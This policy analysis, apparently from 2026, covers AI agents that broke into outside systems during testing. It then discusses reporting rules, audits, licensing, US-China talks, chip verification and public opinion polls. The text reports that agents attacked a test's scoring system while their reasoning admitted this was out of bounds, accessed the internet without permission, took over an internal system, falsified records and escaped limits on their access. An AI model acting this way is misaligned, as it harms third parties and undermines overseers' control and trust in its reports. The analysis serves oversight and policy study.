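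The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Of its 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a scientist from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds but took part anyway, and it didn't improve their scores.

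Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system and shut it down. The leaders handling that incident did not understand how extensively the agents were communicating. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

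Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and told the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, informed Hugging Face that day and told the public the next day.

### The Medicare portal

An earlier break-in took much longer to come to light. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending for an internal test. It broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

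Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents the government gave to parliament. During a review of billions of past agent runs, OpenAI recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It notified Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. OpenAI attributed this second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September without mentioning the incident.

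The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government also planned to investigate why its own systems had not detected the break-in.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

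In late July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured, that the incidents dated back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into systems during an evaluation, apparently Meta's own. On 18 September Google acknowledged that Gemini had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May.

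Much less is public about these cases than about the two at OpenAI. But all of them happened during testing, so a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered them.

### What state law required

California's SB 53 was already in force, but according to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, an official in the state's emergency office, told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says none of the summer's break-ins triggered the law.

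Before passing the bill, legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

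SB 53 covers models that a company uses internally. Large developers must assess whether such a model could evade human oversight. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* says they must normally send the state a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months. But the law sets no standard for containing a model during a test. It also defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far above the harm in these cases. New York's similar RAISE Act had not taken effect, and it would probably have had the same gap.

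Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to undergo yearly outside audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours, including when a model acted on its own in a way that increased the risk of severe harm. OpenAI opposed that bill, arguing partly that federal policy should protect the American lead in AI. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls the gap in the narrower law a mistake.

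### Four kinds of rule

The table gives the likely effect of four rules on each incident, judged from the public record and assuming that companies would have obeyed the rules.

| Incident | Incident reporting | Outside audits | Licence to release a model | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI and Hugging Face** | Could have prevented it if early warnings counted and officials acted within days | Could have prevented it if auditors had power to stop tests | No direct effect | Uncertain |
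| **OpenAI and Medicare** | Notice two to four weeks sooner | Might have found it sooner | No direct effect | Probably little, as the harm was small |
| **Anthropic** | Possibly earlier disclosure | Might have prevented it by finding the misconfigured tests | No direct effect | Uncertain |
| **Google** | Possibly earlier disclosure | Unknown | No direct effect | Uncertain |
| **Meta** | Unknown | Unknown | No direct effect | Probably little if Meta entered only its own systems |

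### Incident reporting

A duty to report break-ins could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed the attack quickly once it understood what had happened. Mandatory reporting of near misses might have done more. The next table shows when OpenAI would have had to report each warning its staff noticed.

| Warning | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised internet access, about 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
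| Security alert, 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Compromised internal system, 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |

Under a 72-hour deadline, officials would have received all three reports before the attack began on 11 July. Under a 15-day deadline, they would have received only the first. They would still have had to understand what they received and persuade or order OpenAI to stop testing. California's emergency office has no power to give such an order, so it is more realistic to expect a shorter deadline to inform officials earlier than to expect it to prevent an attack.

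In the Medicare case, a 15-day deadline would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia and several days before Altman's meeting. A 72-hour deadline would have required one almost four weeks before OpenAI wrote. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI did not know about the break-in.

The report might not have reached Australia either. Under SB 53, developers report to California, which may share the reports with federal and state officials. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A reporting rule would help victims more if it required the developer to notify them directly, through a contact who would recognise the message as urgent.

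A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look hard. OpenAI's own proposal would address this. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get past other organisations' security. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not check this claim, which was outside the scope of their investigation.

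OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June but let the test continue. Under the company's new policy, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A law could require a similar procedure without specifying the software.

Australia has decided to go further than California. Its government accepted 18 recommendations in November, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said AI companies would have to report breaches. But the recommendation on reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after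 OpenAI breach*.

### Outside audits

An auditor would have been most useful on 6 July, after OpenAI had discovered the compromised system and before it resumed testing. An auditor with the authority to keep testing paused until OpenAI had explained the agents' behaviour could have prevented the attack, but one who only wrote an annual report would probably have made no difference.

An auditor might also have misjudged the situation. The agents used several previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI's own security staff thought the repairs were sufficient. Wijk and colleagues examined records and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, although only on a small scale. An auditor therefore needs evidence that the agents cannot alter.

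The investigation after the attack shows what outsiders can learn when a company cooperates, and what the company can withhold. The investigators accepted no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they spent only six days at the company, and the investigation did not cover the earlier incidents or OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they said they had noted any important removal.

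METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these investigations could take weeks or months. The National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence after a plane crash without negotiating access with the airline. A similar body for AI would need to protect trade secrets and details that could help other attackers. It could not have prevented the first incident but might help prevent others.

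### Licensing

A rule requiring a licence to release models would not have applied to the model that did most of the attacking, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The agent in the Medicare case was also internal and lacked the safeguards of a public product.

Examining the product that customers use could even have misled a regulator. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking exercises with ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions, the model's tendency to compromise computer systems fell in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The regulator might have correctly judged the product safe while OpenAI was running a much more dangerous version internally.

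Licensing could also increase the number of dangerous tests. The government cannot decide whether a model is too good at hacking unless somebody measures its ability, and OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure it. A licensing law should therefore require the tests to be contained. A licence for internal use could cover a case like OpenAI's, but it would slow research as well as releases.

### Liability

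The threat of lawsuits, which Sacks relies on, did not prevent these incidents, though it may have prevented others that nobody can count. His argument is also mainly about products that enable serious attacks, whereas these companies were testing models and most of the known damage was limited.

American hacking law is poorly suited to these cases. The main federal statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The statute also excludes civil claims for negligent software design. A victim could still sue for negligence under state law, but would have to prove its losses.

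The Australian case has not led to punishment either. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law, but the police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia is considering a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents.

Holding developers responsible for unintended break-ins would give them a stronger reason to invest in containment, but also a reason to keep quiet about incidents that nobody else had noticed. Australia expects to protect companies that report promptly from some penalties, which would reduce this problem.

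### Whether weak rules were to blame

These cases show that frontier AI is risky under light rules, but not that deregulation caused the incidents. Biden's revoked order did not tell developers how to contain the models they were testing, and no federal rule that Trump removed would clearly have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

The stronger criticism is that legislators declined to adopt rules that might have helped, including SB 1047 and the broader version of SB 53, but those rules would probably have provided only an earlier warning. The public reports contain no evidence that OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July because it feared losing to China.

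Supporters of light regulation can point out that aircraft crash and nuclear plants fail despite detailed safety rules, and that a regulator in 2025 might not have thought to forbid the particular arrangements that failed at OpenAI. This is a good reason to doubt that any law would have prevented every incident, but a weaker argument against reporting and investigation, which helped the aviation and nuclear industries learn from accidents they had not foreseen.

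Supporters can also argue that voluntary disclosure worked. OpenAI published a long technical account of its failures, and several competitors disclosed their own incidents. However, OpenAI's handling of its two cases weakens this argument. It told the public about the Hugging Face attack one day after identifying its agents as the cause, but the victim had already announced the attack. It took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, which nobody there had noticed. The Medicare incident was less urgent and may have been harder to verify, but public attention probably helps explain the difference.

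### Pauses that no law required

The companies also slowed some of their work without a legal order. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model most responsible for the attack on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

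In September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters, it then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses support Sacks's claim that a worried developer can slow down without permission. They also weaken the argument that there is no time for any delay. Two weeks is about 5 to 8% of a six-to-nine-month lead, and OpenAI's August pause affected only part of its work. But the companies acted after their models had broken into other people's systems, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, so a less cautious competitor could have carried on.

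### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for the risks of its models. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

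Anthropic's reasoning matches Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a developer with a small lead has little room for caution. The change shows why voluntary promises are least dependable when the race is close.

The pauses that August show that the new policy did not rule out stopping some work. But a condition based on a developer's lead over its competitors can be hard for outsiders to check, because even the developer may not know what its competitors have kept secret. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but they can change a framework if they publish the new version with a justification. California can therefore enforce a commitment only until the developer removes it from its framework.

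A rule binding all American developers would remove one reason for Anthropic to give up its pledge, because its domestic competitors would have to take the same precautions. The pressure from China would remain, since it depends on the size of the American lead and on whether the two countries can restrain each other.

### Whether rules would protect large companies

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. In October 2025, Sacks similarly accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" by frightening people. OpenAI's request for a tougher SB 53 invites the same suspicion, because competitors would have to pay for a kind of monitoring that OpenAI had already begun to expand.

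The danger depends on how the cost grows with company size. Checking agents' reasoning takes more compute when there are more agents, so a small developer running fewer of them would pay less. A team that can respond to alerts at any hour has a high minimum cost. Filling one position around the clock takes about five people, which is trivial for OpenAI but would be a sixth of the staff at a company of 30.

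Legislators can limit this problem by applying the strictest duties only to developers of very capable models, as SB 53 roughly does with thresholds for computing power and revenue. But a revenue threshold could exempt a small company from those duties even if its model could break into a hospital as easily as a large company's. A threshold based on a model's hacking ability would fit the danger better, though it might burden some start-ups.

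Large companies can also use their influence to weaken rules. The narrowing of SB 53 is better documented than any attempt by OpenAI or Anthropic to use safety rules against smaller competitors. The risk of regulatory capture is therefore a reason to examine who benefits from a law's details, including its exemptions, but it does not by itself favour having no law.

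## Attempts at joint restraint between the United States and China

Rules that bind only American developers leave the pressure from China in place. Supporters of rapid AI development think nobody can remove that pressure, because the two countries cannot slow down together. Since July 2026, AI researchers and executives have proposed ways to do so, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed to talk about AI, but neither government has agreed to slow down.

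### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter calls for an international effort to create those tools, but doesn't ask any company to slow down now (reprinted in thezvi).

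This modest request largely avoids the objection that China would gain. American developers could keep working at full speed while engineers worked out how to verify compliance with a future agreement, and if they failed, the United States would have lost little. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman says that the world may have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

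But the letter doesn't address the hardest questions, which are who would decide when to slow down and what the United States should do if China refused.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei's September essay asks for an actual slowdown. Amodei divides his plan into three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
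2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. They would need government support, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators would barely reduce the United States' lead. China could gain from the second step, but Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Amodei would protect that lead with tighter chip controls and measures against theft and distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he would begin talks with China on narrow subjects, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons. The two countries might later agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves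 its own successors.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work, but the American lead over China is about six to nine months, which is probably too short. If half of any American delay passed on to Chinese developers, as in the earlier example of a 30-day review, an extra year would shorten the lead by six months and two years would shorten it by 12. The United States might just keep its lead after a one-year delay, but it would lose it after two years unless China slowed down as well.

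According to The Indian Express, he argues that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits. But he also fears a catastrophic attack by AI agents within six to 12 months, well before that period ends. If American companies use up their lead by slowing down, Washington will have less to bargain with.

Given the short lead, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead argues that an agreement with China is probably necessary, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they had to.

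A pause would be better evidence of American intentions than a speech, because the United States would have to give something up. For the same reason, it could fail badly. China might use the time to catch up, as Sakharov thought Stalin would have done if the United States had not built the hydrogen bomb.

A milder measure may not need China's consent. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their research. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, or between a fifth and a third of the American lead. The estimate is very uncertain, but it is far below the extreme case, in which the wait uses up the whole lead.

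### Replies to the proposals

On 14 September Trump called Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles, and dismissed the warnings as "a hoax". "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he said, as Garekar reports. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

David Sacks repeated his charge of "regulatory capture", which implies that the rules would protect the leading companies. That contradicts Trump's claim that the same rules would ruin them. Sacks also said that developers can slow down without permission, but this doesn't address their complaint that a company slowing down alone would lose ground. His doubt that China would ever join an agreement is more relevant.

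Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay is evidence that a company can be cautious without an agreement, but it is weak evidence of what Meta would do if caution set it back several months.

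Chinese commentators were suspicious as well. The Global Times accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In June, after Anthropic raised the idea of a pause, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier.

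Chinese officials have some reason to distrust the proposal, because Amodei wants to negotiate with Beijing while denying it chips. Anthropic has described America's task as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage". In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, the policy adviser Falcucci suggests talking instead about what both countries stand to lose. That might help start a negotiation, but it wouldn't settle whether the chip controls stay.

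### The September dialogue and incident channel

Xi visited Washington in late September. The White House then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

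The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. A quick message from Washington could explain the accident and help Chinese engineers stop the agent.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A government may also refuse to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

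Washington also can't warn Beijing about an accident it doesn't know about, and Australia didn't learn of the Medicare break-in for almost three months. A domestic law requiring companies to look for such incidents and report them quickly would make the channel with China more useful.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", in a post quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). An agreement between two countries to limit AI development would not necessarily create a global authority, but it would need inspectors or some other way to verify compliance, and Kratsios might object to those too.

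### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on renting chips took effect. Trump spoke of guardrails on a "minimal basis" but did not define them. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" at the White House the next day, while repeating that whoever won the technology would win. He also told Fox News that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the APEC summit on the same trip, he had opposed anything that would control or stifle AI.

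Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific account of the talks on AI, telling CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

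These are different commitments. If a general orders an attack and AI-controlled drones then choose their own targets, the attack satisfies Bessent's second version because a human launched it, but it breaks the first unless someone approves the targets. The difference matters in practice because Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement Bessent described. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a declaration that same day that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). In November 2024, under Joe Biden and Xi, both governments published statements that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more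 decisions than the 2024 statements but binds the two countries less clearly.

The American and Chinese accounts differ mostly in how much they claim.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September talks | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with both sides agreeing on the name | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Incident channel | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| AI at the Shenzhen meeting | Trump announced "joint guardrails" and moderate regulation | Greater cooperation on AI |
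| Human control of military decisions | Bessent described an agreement | No written confirmation |

The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) is the source for the Chinese name of the dialogue, and The Straits Times summarises China's statement on Shenzhen. The Chinese statement is consistent with what Bessent said but too general to confirm it.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the two countries need to define which decisions must stay with humans. Otherwise, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person who approves hundreds of targets an hour is nominally involved in each decision but may not be exercising any judgement.

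### China's proposal for a world body

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The White House had published its plan for winning the AI race three days earlier. Xi Jinping also promoted the organization at that year's APEC summit.

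The proposal appeals to countries that have little influence over frontier AI. Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that these countries could lose what influence they have if Washington and Beijing treat the technology mainly as a contest. China emphasises sharing AI with developing countries and coordinating national rules, but it has not proposed that the organisation limit how fast anyone develops frontier models.

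The proposal is therefore good evidence that Beijing wants a role in writing international rules, but not that it would accept a slowdown. A slowdown also wouldn't require a large organisation, because the United States and China have nearly all the leading developers. They could begin with an agreement between themselves and ask other countries to join later.

### How inspectors could check an agreement

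Bessent's understanding would be almost impossible to verify, since an army can change the software in its drones within minutes. A limit on frontier development would be easier to verify because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from only a few manufacturers.

Two studies from July 2025 examine how states could verify an AI agreement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking what a country does with its chips. They think states could eventually use these to verify rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Ben Harack and colleagues assume intense competition and skilled cheating. They conclude that states could verify many possible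 agreements without speculative inventions, and some of them with existing hardware.

The table combines Baker's six methods with the more basic work of finding and counting chips.

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Usable now |
| Sales records and physical counts | How many chips a country has and where they are | Usable now, but weak for smuggled chips |
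| Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence | Hidden projects and false declarations | Usable now, with unpredictable results |
| Devices that monitor network traffic | What kind of work the chips are doing | Needs development and testing |
| Sensors that measure power use and other physical signals | Work that does not match a declaration | Needs development and testing |
| Security features built into chips | Where a chip is and how its owner uses it | Partly available, but older chips may lack them |

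Counting chips would start with the factories that make them. Each country would declare its chips, and inspectors would compare the declaration with manufacturers' records and check serial numbers at data centres. Smuggling makes this difficult. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. China also makes its own chips, so inspectors would need access to its factories.

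Dossier's objection that satellites cannot observe AI development is half right. They can show a large data centre and its cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To find that out, inspectors need to see some of the work:

1. The developer declares what each group of chips will do.
2. A monitoring device keeps a tamper-proof record of the data passing between chips.
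3. Inspectors choose parts of the record at random.
4. A secure computer that both governments trust repeats the calculations and reports only whether the results match.

The last step matters because neither country would want inspectors to read its models' parameters or its customers' data. The computer must reveal any cheating and nothing else, and engineers would have to convince both governments that it does.

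Inspectors could check a random sample of declared chips instead of all of them. If 1% of them were doing forbidden work, a sample of 300 would catch at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). But these checks cannot find undeclared chips, so inspectors would also need informants and intelligence.

Amodei's speed limit would be harder to verify than a cap on training. Automated research consists partly of running finished models, which can look much like serving customers. Inspectors would have to know what the models were working on as well as how many chips were running them.

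### How long cheating could go unseen

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored facility. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit, and a few hidden chips would therefore pose little threat.

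A larger secret project could be. The next table estimates how long hidden H100s would take to complete 10^26 operations, the level at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. It assumes each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Hidden chips | Time needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 8 years | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10,000 | About 9.5 months | 14 megawatts |
| 100,000 | About 1 month | 140 megawatts |

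A project with 100,000 chips would be quick but hard to hide, because it would use as much electricity as a small city. A project with 10,000 chips is probably the most worrying, because it could fit into an ordinary industrial site and finish in less than a year.

Nobody knows how quickly inspectors would find the project. Suppose, for illustration, that Baker's six methods work independently and each has a 5% chance of exposing it in any month. Together they would have a 26% chance each month, and about a 95% chance over 9.5 months. With only the methods available today, which are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, the chance over the same period would be about 77%. A state that was good at hiding things could fool several methods at once, which would lower these figures. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which no inspectors could visit, stayed largely hidden for well over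 a decade.

Better algorithms would make cheating easier over time. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years 10,000 hidden chips could match the original model in about five weeks instead of 9.5 months. A treaty would therefore have to lower its limits regularly or restrict research into better algorithms, which is much harder to detect than a data centre. The 2025 treaty proposal says it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could weaken it and the political will does not exist.

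Someone has to build and test the missing equipment before an agreement can depend on it. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and guidelines for rapid AI progress. These preparations would cost little even if no agreement followed. Some of the tools would also help enforce American export controls. For example, the tracking that the Chip Security Act would require could also help count chips under a treaty.

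### Shared interest or cheap talk

The talks are some evidence that the American and Chinese governments see a common danger. Both confirmed the incident channel, although Trump had dismissed talk of AI disasters less than two weeks earlier. They kept meeting during new chip controls and a spying scandal at Nvidia. Analysts told CBS News that the September summit was important because it created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

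But the two governments have so far promised only things that demand little of them. Neither has shared a test method, opened a data centre to inspectors or delayed a model. Bessent said the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, in which the United States "must stay ahead". Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg, in the article carried by The Straits Times, that the Shenzhen summit would not change Washington's decision to compete with China.

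The second reading fits the record better at present, at least on the pace of development. Washington and Beijing have not agreed to slow down, but neither government seems to have seriously tried. Trump rejects a slowdown even at home, so the United States has not offered China one. The lack of an agreement therefore does not establish the claim, made by supporters of speed, that the two governments cannot reach one.

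Deregulation makes such an offer harder to carry out. A president who wanted to promise China a slowdown would need the power to slow American companies and to let inspectors into their data centres. No federal law clearly gives the government either power over frontier development, although Trump says it already has great power over the companies. A law such as the SAFE AI Act would provide part of what a future agreement needs, even if the United States never used it to slow down alone.

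Agreements that demand little can lead to ones that demand more. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, and that August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But they did not agree to limit their nuclear missiles until 1972, nine years later. If Amodei is right that AI could become catastrophically dangerous within a year or so, diplomacy at that speed would be far too slow.

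## Surveys and simulation exercises

Any agreement to slow down, and most domestic rules, would need voters to accept some risk of falling behind China. In polls, most Americans prefer caution to speed, though the margin depends heavily on the question asked. Simulation exercises add to this evidence by making players decide what to do while a rival seems to be catching up.

### Safety rules against speed

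*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project between 25 April and 5 May 2025. The Project is a think tank that promotes American technological strength against China. Respondents were asked whether the government should keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent wanted to keep the rules, 9% preferred speed and 11% were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

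The sponsor had no obvious reason to want this result, which makes it more credible. But the question combined AI safety and data security, so someone who only wanted to protect their medical records would have given the same answer as someone worried about loss of control. Gallup also didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep or how much delay they would accept.

In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have wanted both the lead and safety rules (80 + 79 − 100), so many Americans evidently don't think that wanting the lead means giving up the rules.

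A more recent poll came two weeks after Amodei's September essay. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Republicans were less worried than Democrats, but 54% of Republicans also said "too quickly". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten respondents called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

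In a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025, majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, yet they favoured five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. This is some evidence against an argument that supporters of speed could make, that people favour regulation because they have not thought about its costs.

Groups that campaign for regulation get similar results, but their questions sometimes omit moderate options. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach, asked 1,228 people to choose between banning the development of more powerful AI and having no regulation. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 48% chose the ban and 18% chose no regulation. Hardly anyone in Congress proposes either policy, so the answers are weak evidence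 of what the public thinks about a bill that requires audits.

### When the question names China

Several polls mention China in different ways. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes an Axios Harris poll that asked whether companies should advance AI rapidly or get it right even if progress was slower. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters that described rapid development as a way "to stay ahead of countries like China". Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters on 9 and 10 March which was the bigger risk, limited regulation or strict regulation that "might allow countries like China" to become the world leader. The poll *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September whether they put safety or innovation first.

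| Poll | How the choice mentions rivals | Caution | Speed | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | No mention | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | No mention | 77% | 23% | None reported |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Speed keeps the country ahead of China | About 80% | About 20% | None reported |
| Napolitan, March 2026 | Strict rules might let China lead | 43% | 33% | 23% |
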